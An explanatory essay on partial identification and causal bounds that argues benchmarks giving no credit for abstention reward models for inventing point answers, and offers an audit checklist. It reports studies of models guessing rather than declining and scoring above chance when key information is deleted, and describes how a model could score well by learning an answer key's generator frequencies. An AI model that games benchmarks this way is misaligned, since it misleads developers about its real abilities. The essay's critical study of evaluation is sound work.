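# Benchmarks that reward invented answers to questions the data cannot settle, and how to score them better

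## What it means that data cannot determine a quantity

A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for grading the answers, and AI developers use benchmarks to measure and compare their systems. In some benchmarks, a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) is given a table of data and asked for a number, such as how much a drug raises the recovery rate. For some of these questions, the table doesn't contain enough information to determine the number. Even if the table has a million rows and the arithmetic is easy, two analysts who make no mistakes can defend different answers. If the grader gives credit only for a single number, the model still has to supply one to get credit.

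Economists and statisticians study such questions under the name of identification. The *target quantity* is the number that would answer the question. It is *identified* if the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the kind supplied would fix it to one value, and *unidentified* if at least two values would be consistent with both. If the data supplied are hospital records, for example, unlimited data means unlimited hospital records, not data from a randomized trial.

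### Identification and estimation

Suppose a hospital follows 1,000 patients, half of whom take a treatment, and 70% of the treated recover, compared with 40% of the untreated. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points because chance affects which patients are in the sample. With 100,000 patients, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points. Estimation is the problem of reducing that margin, while identification is the problem of determining what the gap would mean if the margin were zero.

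The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalized the distinction in 1949, as Manski recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). Koopmans imagined an analyst who knows the entire probability distribution that the observations come from. A finite sample can only approximate that distribution, though the approximation improves as the sample grows. If the analyst still can't determine a quantity, more observations from the same distribution won't determine it either.

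Missing data are the simplest example. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a survey of homeless people in which interviewers return after six months to see who has a home, but can find only some of the original group. Suppose, hypothetically, that they find 80% of the group and half of those have a home. Then 40% of the group certainly have homes. The missing 20% might all have homes or all lack them, so the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Interviewing ten times as many people would not narrow this range, because ten times as many would go missing. The range would shrink if the interviewers found more of the missing people or knew something about why they went missing. In Manski's terms, this is an identification problem, which only better data can help solve.

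### Two worlds with the same data

In the patient example, we can ignore sampling error by treating the percentages as exact. The quantity we want is the *average treatment effect*, which is the mean outcome if everyone took the treatment minus the mean outcome if no one did. With recovery scored as 1 and non-recovery as 0, this is the difference between two recovery rates. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, but only one of them happens.

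Here are two ways the world might be.

In world A, a coin flip decides who takes the treatment, so the two groups are otherwise alike. 40% of people recover with or without treatment, 30% recover only with it, and 30% don't recover either way. The average treatment effect is therefore 0.30.

In world B, the treatment does nothing, so the average treatment effect is 0. Recovery depends only on a hidden trait. Everyone who has it recovers, and no one else does. The trait is present in 70% of people who take the treatment and 40% of people who don't.

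| Share of the population | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 0.50 × (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.35 | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 |
| Treated, not recovered | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 |
| Untreated, recovered | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 |
| Untreated, not recovered | 0.50 × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 |

The two columns match in every cell. Only treatment and recovery were recorded, so these four shares are all that anyone could learn from the data. The shares are the same whether the treatment rescues 30% of the population or nobody, so no analysis of the data can tell which is true.

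### The range that the data allow

The data still rule out some answers. The economist Charles Manski worked out how much they rule out in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990), and the derivation takes only a few lines.

Two numbers are missing from the table. Let q be the share of the untreated who would have recovered with treatment, and r the share of the treated who would have recovered without it. Then:

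- If everyone took the treatment, the recovery rate would be 0.35 + 0.5q.
- If no one took it, the rate would be 0.20 + 0.5r.
- The average treatment effect is the difference, 0.15 + 0.5(q − r).

World A has q = 0.7 and r = 0.4, which gives an effect of 0.30. World B has q = 0.4 and r = 0.7, which gives an effect of 0. Without further assumptions, q and r can each be anything from 0 to 1. The effect is smallest when q = 0 and r = 1, at −0.35, and largest when q = 1 and r = 0, at 0.65. These are the *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that fit the data and assumptions. Every value between them also fits, and the whole range, including the bounds, is the *identified set*.

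The bottom end describes a population that is possible, though it looks strange. All of the treated would have recovered if left alone, so the treatment harmed the 15% of the population who took it and stayed ill. All of the untreated would have stayed ill if treated, so treatment would have harmed the 20% who recovered without it. In total, treatment is harmful for 35% of the population and helps no one.

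For a yes-or-no outcome, bounds derived this way are always exactly 1 wide, half the logical range from −1 to 1. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, points out that they also always include zero, so without assumptions the data can never settle even whether a treatment helps or harms. If the outcome has no ceiling or floor, the bounds are infinite, because the unseen outcomes could take arbitrarily large values.

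Bounds this wide have long put people off. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953, but dropped them because they were often so conservative, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The complaint is fair as a point about usefulness, but getting a narrower answer from the same data requires an additional assumption.

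Some assumptions narrow the bounds considerably. One is that the treatment harms no one. Everyone who recovered untreated would then have recovered with treatment, so q is at least 0.4, and everyone who stayed ill despite treatment would have stayed ill without it, so r is at most 0.7. The lower bound on the effect rises to zero, as Molinari shows in general form. A second assumption is that the people who took the treatment were in better shape to begin with, meaning that they would do at least as well as the untreated if both groups took the treatment, and also if neither did. The course notes *Manski Bounds* combine these two assumptions. For the patients here, together they cap the effect at the raw gap of 0.30.

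| Assumption | What it implies for q and r | Average treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | each between 0 and 1 | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| Treatment harms no one | q at least 0.4, r at most 0.7 | 0 to 0.65 |
| Treatment harms no one, and the treated were in better shape anyway | both between 0.4 and 0.7 | 0 to 0.30 |
| A coin flip decided who took the treatment | q = 0.7, r = 0.4 | exactly 0.30 |

The third row ranges from world B to world A, so both worlds remain possible even under two fairly strong assumptions.

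People often use the assumption in the last row, that treatment was as good as random, because it produces a number. They often have good reason to, since the assumption is true by design if treatment was assigned by a coin flip. Without random assignment, though, the table of outcomes can't show that the assumption is wrong. Manski stresses that no data of this kind could change the mind of a researcher who believes it, and gives an example in which the belief reverses the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose a treatment improves everyone's outcome by the same amount, but only people who would do badly even with it receive it. The treated then have worse outcomes than the untreated, and the researcher concludes that a helpful treatment is harmful.

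Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a general trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. In his view, researchers feel pressure to ignore it because their colleagues and the public reward definite findings.

### Causal models, confounding and instruments

The hidden trait in world B is a *confounder*, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The trait might instead only accompany whatever makes people seek treatment, but the effect would still be confounded. Confounding is the usual reason an average treatment effect is unidentified, and researchers describe it with a *structural causal model*, which has one equation per variable. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes plus a random term for everything left out. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. World B's graph has arrows from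 trait to treatment and from trait to recovery, but none from treatment to recovery.

A model like this distinguishes observing who took a treatment from intervening to set who takes it. To find out what would happen if everyone took the treatment, one deletes the equation that normally determines who takes it, sets treatment to "yes" for everybody, and computes the rest. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) defines the average treatment effect as the difference in average outcomes between two such interventions. An effect is identified when every model consistent with the data and the graph gives the same answer. Formal procedures can certify from the graph whether an effect is identified.

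If the confounder was recorded, *adjustment* solves the problem. Suppose the hospital had tested every patient for the trait in world B. Every patient with the trait recovers, treated or not, and no patient without it does. The gap between treated and untreated is zero within each group, so the average gap is also zero. The raw gap of 0.30 comes entirely from the different mix of patients among the treated and the untreated. In general, adjustment compares treated with untreated people who share the same values of the common causes, then averages the comparisons, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. This requires that every group contain both treated and untreated people, and that no common cause be missing. Variables that the treatment changes should be left out, because holding them fixed can remove part of the effect one wants to measure.

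When an important common cause is missing from the data, an *instrumental variable* may help, meaning something that shifts who gets the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents invented scenarios with matching data, includes an example about farming. A subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation erodes soil. The permeability of the subsoil affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has measured it, so an analyst cannot adjust for it. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, however, so changes in erosion that accompany the subsidy carry some information about the effect of irrigation.

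How much we can learn from the data depends on what else we assume. If irrigation has the same effect on every field, the instrument can determine that effect. If the effect varies, the instrument may not determine the average over all fields, because farmers might irrigate some fields with or without the subsidy and never irrigate others. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) explains that no one can estimate the average outcome without treatment for people who always take it, or the average outcome with treatment for people who never take it. The data can then only give bounds on the average effect over the whole population.

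Manski gives an example of how an instrument narrows bounds. Three clinicians treat different patients, and considering each clinician separately gives ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1 for the probability of survival under some treatment. If the three groups of patients would respond alike, the true probability must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The second range sets the upper end and the third sets the lower, so the first has no effect on the result, even though it is the narrowest.

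Economists disagree about what to report in such cases. Under certain assumptions, an instrument identifies the average effect among the people whose treatment it changes, and many researchers report that number. *Instrumental Variables* recommends reporting it along with the bounds, since two data sets can have identical bounds even though only one of them contains good evidence that anybody benefits. Manski objects that this effect is the wrong one for policy, and that researchers choose it because it comes with a point estimate. His objection seems right for a test question about the whole population. A precise estimate of the effect on a subgroup may be well worth knowing, but it doesn't answer that question.

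### Equations and labels

The definition of identification doesn't mention causes. A quantity can be unidentified simply because there is one equation and two unknowns. Suppose a scale shows that parcels X and Y together weigh 10 kilograms. X could weigh anything between 0 and 10. Weighing the pair a thousand times would give a more accurate total, but we still wouldn't know how much X weighs. Weighing X alone would give us the answer.

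If there is also a parcel Z, and Y and Z together weigh 7 kilograms, we have two equations and three unknowns, and none of the three weights is identified. But the difference between X and Z is identified, because it is 10 − 7 = 3 kilograms whatever Y weighs. The same data can therefore identify one quantity but not another, so identification applies to a particular quantity rather than a whole data set.

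A more surprising case arises when language models are used to label data. A company wants to know what share of its chatbot's responses are toxic, and asks several models to mark each response "toxic" or "not toxic". Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the models' errors can follow any pattern, the true share can be anything from 0 to 1. The pattern of marks the company sees is a mixture of the pattern for toxic responses and the pattern for harmless ones, weighted by the true share of each. Because the errors can follow any pattern, these two patterns could be identical, in which case the marks have no relation to toxicity. The mixture is then the same at any weights, so every share fits the data.

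That is an extreme supposition, but mild assumptions don't exclude it. Even if toxic responses must get at least as many "toxic" marks as harmless ones, the two patterns can still be equal. Asking more models, or asking the same model again, doesn't help either. An older method for combining fallible raters avoids the problem by assuming that they err independently. Chen and colleagues don't make that assumption for language models, which share training data and often learn from one another's outputs. They also show that, as a result, any procedure that reports an interval and misses the true share at most 5% of the time must report the useless interval from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, no matter how large the sample.

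Outside knowledge of how accurate the models are makes it possible to put bounds on the true share of toxic responses. Suppose a model marks a share m of all responses as toxic, catches at least a fraction a of the truly toxic ones, and clears at least a fraction b of the harmless ones. The true share then lies between (m + b − 1)/b and m/a. Chen and colleagues apply this to 1,000 responses that experts had also judged, using labels from three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2). GPT-4 marked 56.2% as toxic. Comparing its marks with the experts' gave cautious accuracy figures of a = 0.755 and b = 0.823, and hence a range of 0.468 to 0.744. The other two models gave wider ranges that didn't narrow this one.

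According to the experts, the true share was 0.650, which is inside the range and well away from the 0.562 obtained by taking GPT-4's marks at face value. The test is a little generous because the accuracy figures came from the same 1,000 responses, and the paper recommends a separate sample for real use. Still, checking the labels against the truth narrowed the range, which had been 0 to 1, enough for a company to act on it. Collecting more unchecked labels would not have narrowed it.

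### Unlearned facts and undetermined quantities

A language model may be unable to give the population of a small town because the figure was rare in its training text, or absent from it. But the figure is recorded in a census table. A larger model might be able to give it, and a model with a search engine could find it. When a model declines to answer such a question, the reason is a limit of that model.

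The treatment effect for the patients above also has a true value, since only one of the possible worlds is the real one. But even a perfect reasoner could not determine that value from the table. Getting further requires a new kind of data, such as a randomized trial or a test for the hidden trait, or an assumption that someone is willing to defend. Declining to give a value, or *abstention*, is therefore a correct response for every test-taker, however capable.

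In practice, it can be unclear whether the data determine a quantity. If the question concerns a real drug, a model may have been trained on a published trial, which gives it extra data. Whether that trial counts as part of the data depends on what the question allows. Invented scenarios, such as the farms in *CausalDS*, mostly avoid this problem because they have no published trials.

The distinction also affects what "hallucination" should mean. People usually use the word for a false statement that a model makes with confidence. That definition works for the town, where the answer can be compared with the census, but not for an unidentified quantity. A model that answers 0.30 for the patients is right in world A and wrong in world B, even though it was given the same table in both. Leban and colleagues accordingly treat abstention as the correct answer when the data and assumptions don't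 warrant a causal claim, and describe a model that answers anyway as hallucinating. In this setting, then, a *hallucination* is a stated value that the data and assumptions don't warrant, even if it happens to be right.

Under that definition, a model can still give many informative answers. The table fully supports "between −0.35 and 0.65". It also fully supports "0.30, if a coin flip decided who took the treatment", because that answer includes the assumption the number depends on, but it doesn't support "0.30" alone.

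## Why scoring for a single number rewards invented ones

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so a test-taker who is unsure loses nothing by guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds whatever the question and whatever the test-taker knows. The problem is worse when the data can't settle the question, because guessing is the only way to score.

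### Why a guess beats declining

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it gives every possible answer either 0 or 1. They assume that it gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other answer, and that the test-taker doesn't know which. Their Observation 1 is that an abstention never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes.

Suppose there are n possible answers besides abstaining, and the test-taker assigns each a probability of being correct. At least one of them is correct, so the probabilities add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least 1/n. An answer's expected score is its probability of being correct, so the best guess earns at least 1/n on average, while abstaining earns 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. A guess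 of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of abstaining.

The proof requires a finite list of answers. A treatment effect could be any of infinitely many numbers, but graders round numerical answers or allow a margin, so a finite list can cover the possible range. For the hospital patients, the data put the average treatment effect anywhere from −0.35 to 0.65. If the grader accepts any answer within 0.05 of the truth, the ten answers −0.30, −0.20 and so on up to 0.60 cover that whole range. Someone who picks one of the ten at random will earn at least 0.1 points on average without looking at the data any further.

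The result depends on abstentions earning 0. Some benchmarks list "unknown" as the correct answer to certain questions, and a well-informed test-taker will choose it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias, in which one question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

### How common this grading is

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks, taken from four popular leaderboards, treat "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit. These include multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics, and SWE-bench, which asks models to repair real software. On SWE-bench, a model scores 0 whether it submits a repair that fails the tests or admits that it found no repair. The exception was WildBench, which uses another language model to rate answers to real users' requests from 1 to 10.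 Even there, the instructions suggest that an answer that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer that contains factual errors should get a 5 or 6.

The survey covers only ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence, so we can't infer from it how the hundreds of others are scored. Giving no credit for "I don't know" on a mathematics problem is also reasonable if the aim is to measure how many problems a model can solve. But it becomes a problem when people use the same score to choose between models that differ in how readily they guess.

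SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how large that difference can be. Kalai and colleagues ran two older OpenAI models on it without telling them how wrong answers would count:

| Response | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini because it answered far more questions. For each additional correct answer, it gave about twelve additional wrong ones. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini's higher score does not seem to come from greater knowledge.

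Benchmark scores can change how models behave only if developers act on them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do, using the scores to choose training data, methods and models. They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. It reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. This is good evidence that judging models by accuracy alone favors guessing, though it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks.

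### When the grader knows what the data can't reveal

On SimpleQA, a developer can also raise the score by teaching a model more facts or giving it a search engine. The earlier version of the paper, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that a model with search still gains by guessing whenever the search fails. The search always fails when the question concerns an unidentified quantity in an invented scenario.

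A grader can mark such an answer right or wrong because many benchmarks use data simulated by a program called a generator. The generator picks a world, computes the treatment effect from that world's equations, and produces a table of data that omits the hidden trait. It saves the effect in the *answer key*, the record of what the grader treats as correct.

Benchmark authors simulate data because real data leave one of each patient's two potential outcomes unseen, so the true effect is rarely available to grade against. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this the main obstacle to building benchmarks for causal questions. Some authors compromise by using real people's characteristics and simulating only the outcomes. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) tests an AI agent on 231 simulated data sets from 77 generating processes. A simulated answer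 key does no harm if the effect is identified, because a careful analysis of enough data will lead to the number in the key. If the effect is unidentified, the key contains information that the test-taker cannot get.

Consider the two worlds that produce the same hospital table, world A with an effect of 0.30 and world B with an effect of 0. Suppose a benchmark's generator picks world A 40% of the time and world B 60% of the time, and the grader accepts answers within 0.05 of the truth. Then:

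- "0.30" earns 0.4 points on average.
- "0" earns 0.6 points on average.
- "Between −0.35 and 0.65" earns nothing, because it isn't a single number.
- "Cannot be determined" earns nothing.

The answer "0" scores best, but the data don't support it over "0.30". Both worlds produce any given table with the same probability, say p, so the chance that a table came from world A is 0.4p / (0.4p + 0.6p) = 0.4, the same as before seeing the table. With a million patients it would still be 0.4. If the benchmark's author changed the program to pick world A 70% of the time, "0.30" would score best, even though the tables would look the same.

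The best policy is therefore to learn which values the generator tends to make correct for which kinds of story. A model can learn this without seeing the program if its developers train it on many questions from the same source and reward correct answers. The resulting score would look like skill at causal reasoning.

This can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have identified answers and the other half are the two-world question. A model that gets every identified question right and declines the others scores 50%. A model that gets only 80% of the identified questions right but always answers "0" to the others scores 40% + 30% = 70%. The first model loses by 20 points and can't catch up by getting better at analysis, because it already correctly answers every question the data can settle.

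Background knowledge doesn't justify the second model's answer. Most new treatments may do little, and a good statistician takes that into account, but whoever wrote the program for an invented benchmark chose its frequencies, and they needn't resemble those of real treatments. Even if they did, this knowledge would support "there is a 60% chance that the effect is 0", not "the effect is 0".

### When the key is a published estimate

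Instead of simulating data, a benchmark's author can take a real data set and use the estimate from a published study as the answer key. The key is only as good as the study's assumptions. Suppose researchers published an effect of 0.30 for the hospital patients because they judged that treatment was as good as randomly assigned. A model that answers "0.30" gets full credit whether or not it noticed the assumption, while a model that finds the assumption doubtful and reports a range gets none.

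Another team might analyze the same records under different assumptions and publish 0.10. The answer marked correct would then depend on which paper the benchmark's author had read. Manski calls such conflicts "dueling certitudes", and in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018) he illustrates them with criminal justice research, where studies report contradictory findings without expressing doubt. A model that does well against such answer keys has learned what researchers in a field usually assume. This helps if the task is to replicate their work, but the assumptions may still be false.

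A published key can be much more trustworthy if it comes from an experiment. The best-known example is a job-training program that the economist Robert LaLonde studied. The program assigned training at random, so the training's effect on earnings can be estimated with confidence. The key is therefore sound, but if a benchmark supplies the trainees' records alongside those of people outside the experiment, the data may not identify the effect that the experiment measured. The published effect, $1,794, is also famous, so an agent could recite it from its training text. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* explains that the researchers had to rule this out when they tested their agent on this example.

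One improvement is to grade the assumptions along with the number. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), which uses real data sets, requires a model to specify how the data are supposed to reveal the effect, so a grader can see the assumptions behind the estimate. But its prompt still asks for a point estimate and a standard error, and a standard error covers only the uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove.

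### Measuring the size of the error doesn't help

Perhaps the problem is all-or-nothing grading, and a grader should instead measure how far each answer is from the truth. The usual measures are squared error and absolute error, averaged over many questions, with a lower average being better.

Let a be the answer to the two-world question, with world A again making up 40% of the cases. The expected squared error is 0.4(a − 0.30)² + 0.6a², which is smallest at a = 0.12, the average of the two effects weighted by how often each occurs. The mean of the guesser's beliefs always minimizes expected squared error, because that error equals the variance of the beliefs plus the squared distance between the answer and their mean. With absolute error, the best answer is the median of the beliefs, which here is 0.

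| Scoring rule | Best answer if world A makes up 40% of cases | Best answer if world A makes up 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if within 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Squared error | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0.30 |

Every entry in the table depends on the generator, and none comes from the patients' data. Squared error even rewards an answer that is wrong in both worlds.

These rules also can't score an abstention, since we can't subtract the truth from "cannot be determined". If a grader leaves abstentions out of the average, skipping difficult questions can improve a score, even when the data determine the answers. If the grader counts an abstention as a very large error, guessing becomes the best policy again. A penalty somewhere in between might work, but the error formula doesn't determine how large it should be.

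### The same pressure on human analysts

Human experts face a similar incentive. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for firm predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed laws would affect the US federal budget. In March 2010, it predicted that the health care reform known as Obamacare would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In March 2017, it predicted that a bill to repeal part of that reform would reduce them by $337 billion. The office acknowledged in the second report that its figure was uncertain, but gave no range.

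Such forecasts depend on how millions of people, employers and insurers will react to a law that doesn't exist yet. The economist Alan Auerbach wrote in 1996 that similar forecasts for tax changes are often so uncertain that one could honestly report a number twice or half as large. Yet Congress wants one figure, and Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, told Manski in 2010 that he expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed uncertainty. CBO said in February 2025 that it gives a specific amount, generally near the middle of the likely outcomes, rather than a range.

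Consultants face the same demand. When Manski presented early work on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." In a story economists like to tell, President Lyndon Johnson responded to a forecast by saying, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

Climate scientists usually take more care to describe their uncertainty, but they have also felt pressure to give a single number. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) describes how they have combined several models' forecasts into one, partly because they believed policymakers needed a single forecast. They often take a simple average, which gives every model equal weight without a convincing reason. Like the 0.12 in the two-world example, the result can be a compromise that matches none of the models' forecasts.

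Researchers can also defend choosing one explanation by saying it is the simplest. Manski points out that the economist Milton Friedman recommended this while admitting that the choice must be partly arbitrary. Simplicity wouldn't help much in the hospital example, because each world is simpler in one way: world A has no hidden trait, and the treatment in world B does nothing.

Manski's evidence about motives is mostly anecdotal, as he says, and nobody has measured how much certainty these incentives produce. The mathematical argument about benchmarks doesn't depend on that evidence. The comparison suggests we shouldn't expect intelligence or training to remove the problem, since the people who supply these figures often know how unreliable they are.

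### Do decision-makers need a number?

There is a serious argument for single numbers. The hospital must decide whether to offer the treatment, and the answer "cannot be determined" doesn't help it choose. If it cares only about the average number of recoveries, it doesn't need a range either. It should offer the treatment if the mean of its beliefs about the effect is above zero.

That is correct, but the mean describes somebody's beliefs. If the hospital has good reason to give world A a 40% chance and world B a 60% chance, 0.12 is a useful summary. But if the percentages came from a benchmark author's program, the hospital has no reason to use them. An analyst who reports 0.12 without explaining where it came from hides what the hospital most needs to judge.

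It's also possible to decide without any probabilities. Manski recommends a rule called minimax regret. The regret of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best decision would have been, and the rule is to choose the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose that the hospital treats a share s of its future patients, who resemble the past ones, and that the effect lies between −0.35 and 0.65. If the effect is 0.65, the hospital should have treated everyone, and its regret is 0.65(1 − s). If the effect is −0.35, it should have treated no one, and its regret is 0.35s. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at s = 0.65:

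- Treating no one risks a loss of 65 recoveries per 100 patients.
- Treating everyone risks a loss of 35.
- Treating 65% risks a loss of about 23.

If treating similar patients differently is unacceptable, the rule favors treating everyone. But if the hospital can choose the 65% by lottery, it will also be running an experiment that reveals the effect. Manski notes that people who act as if they already know the answer have no reason to spread their risks or gather more information. An invented "0.30" would lead the hospital to treat everyone and learn much less. Manski and his coauthors have applied the same rule to climate policy, using several conflicting climate models without averaging them.

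Manski also finds little support in psychology for the claim that people can't cope with uncertainty. He does accept single figures in one case, accounting. The US government can't divide House seats among the states using a range of population counts, so it needs a rule for producing one count per state, and everyone has to accept the result. For the CBO, Manski (2014) suggests publishing a low and a high estimate and, if the accounts require a single figure, using a convention to choose a point between them.

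A benchmark can do the same by asking for the midpoint of the bounds, which for the hospital is 0.15, or for the effect assuming treatment was as good as random, which is 0.30. Each question has one correct answer that anyone can work out from the table, so a benchmark can fairly require a number. But needing a number doesn't justify asking simply for "the effect", comparing the answer with a value the table doesn't reveal, and giving no credit to a model that points this out.

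## Checking an existing benchmark for the fault

An auditor can find this fault without running a single model. The materials are the questions as the test-taker sees them, the answer key and the grading code. There are six things to ask, in this order:

1. Is every target identified under assumptions that the test-taker is told?
2. Where does the answer key come from?
3. Can a test-taker answer "not identifiable" or give bounds?
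4. What does a blank earn?
5. Does the score separate identification from estimation?
6. What share of the questions is unidentified?

The order matters because a benchmark whose targets are all identified can give nothing for blanks without rewarding invented answers to unanswerable questions.

### Testing whether targets are identified

To check a benchmark, you can draw a random sample of its questions. For each one, you write down everything the test-taker is told, then try to construct two worlds that agree with all of it but have different answers, like worlds A and B in the hospital example. If you can, the target is unidentified. When a question comes with a causal graph, programs such as DoWhy can often determine whether the target is identified.

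CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, should pass this check. A program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, turns them into a short story, and adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely. The story includes the probabilities needed for the answer. But in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026), Dai, Liu and colleagues checked 50 CLadder questions by hand while building their own benchmark, UniCo. They judged that two lacked necessary information, five were ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer in the key.

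Such judgments are easy to get wrong. In one CLadder question, jyka affects yupt, yupt affects kwox, and there are no other causal relationships. The probability of kwox is 3% with jyka and 3% without it. Does jyka make kwox more likely through yupt? The answer in the key is no, which is right if the figures are exact. Jyka can affect kwox only through yupt, so the effect through yupt is the whole effect, 3% − 3% = 0, in every world that fits the data. Dai and colleagues object that this effect is unidentified because the question gives no probabilities for yupt. Their objection would hold if jyka could also affect kwox directly, because a positive effect through yupt could then cancel a negative direct one.

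The answer to another of their examples, from a similar benchmark called CaLM, depends on whether "salary" and "income" mean the same thing. Education affects job title and salary, and income affects job title. The task is to calculate how much a high income, compared with a low one, changes the chance of a low job title among people with high incomes. The answer key gives −0.3546, the difference between 0.3018 for people with high incomes and 0.6564 for people with low incomes. If salary and income are the same variable, education is a confounder and the effect is unidentified. The share of people with high incomes who would have had low job titles on low incomes could be anything from 0 to 1, so the effect is between −0.698 and 0.302. If salary and income are separate variables, nothing confounds the comparison and the key is correct. An auditor should record this question as ambiguous.

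A sample of 50 questions gives only a rough estimate of how common the fault is. Dai and colleagues marked two of the 50 questions sampled from CLadder as lacking information, which is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, or about 50 to 1,400 of CLadder's 10,112 questions. They marked none of the 50 sampled from CaLM, although they had found the income example elsewhere in that benchmark. Finding none in a sample of 300 would put the rate below about 1%.

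The usual problem with questions about real data is that they leave out the assumptions needed to answer them. *CauSciBench* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues) includes the question "What is the effect of education on earnings?", with data from a 1976 survey of young men. The answer, 0.132, comes from a 1993 paper by the economist David Card that used living near a four-year college as an instrument. That works only if living near a college affects wages solely through education. The description lists the variable but gives no reason to believe this. The estimate may also apply only to men whose schooling depended on having a college nearby, and the question doesn't say whose earnings it is about. A model has to work out which assumption and which group the researcher had in mind.

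### Deleting the information that identifies the answer

An auditor who can run models can also delete the information that identifies the answer and check whether scores fall to chance. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tried this on newly generated CLadder questions in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing the first probability, the second, or all of them lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from random guessing. The right response would have been "There isn't enough information", which a yes-or-no format doesn't allow.

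Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data. A simple classifier trained on surface features of the questions got 87% right, which is good evidence that such patterns exist. But the deletion results can be partly explained without them. When Dai and colleagues randomly generated questions about average treatment effects, 73.5% needed only a plain comparison of the two groups, so a model without the graph can often answer correctly by assuming there is no confounding.

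A model can also make a sensible guess when one probability is missing. If 90% of treated patients recover and the figure for untreated patients is missing, "treatment helps" is probably right, because most possible figures are below 90%. If both figures were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, guesses like this would be right 75% of the time. This can't explain the scores when all the probabilities are missing. Under either explanation, though, an auditor would find that the grader gives credit for guesses.

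### Where the answer key comes from

An answer key computed from a simulation should be exactly right about the simulated world, apart from programming errors. An auditor can check for these by recomputing a few answers. In the CLadder question with the wrong key, the probability of an event is 0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.41, but the answer in the key is that the event is more likely than not.

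The more serious problem is an answer key that gives the correct value for an unidentified quantity, meaning one the data cannot determine. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates data sets for testing causal-analysis software. Users can set it to hide some variables, including confounders. The program computes the true effect from the full model and scores each method by its squared error, but it doesn't mark which effects are unidentified.

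Panayiotou and colleagues acknowledge that the error then means something different. If the identifying assumptions hold, it measures how accurately a method estimates. If they don't, it also reflects what the method tends to assume when the data can't settle the answer. An average over both kinds of question is hard to interpret. For the two hospital worlds, with world A making up 40% of cases, the lowest expected squared error any method can achieve is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.30² = 0.0216, by answering 0.12. The program lets users avoid this mixture by testing identified and unidentified effects in separate runs. The fault also matters less here than in a benchmark for language models, because the methods tested are built to return estimates and can't learn to decline.

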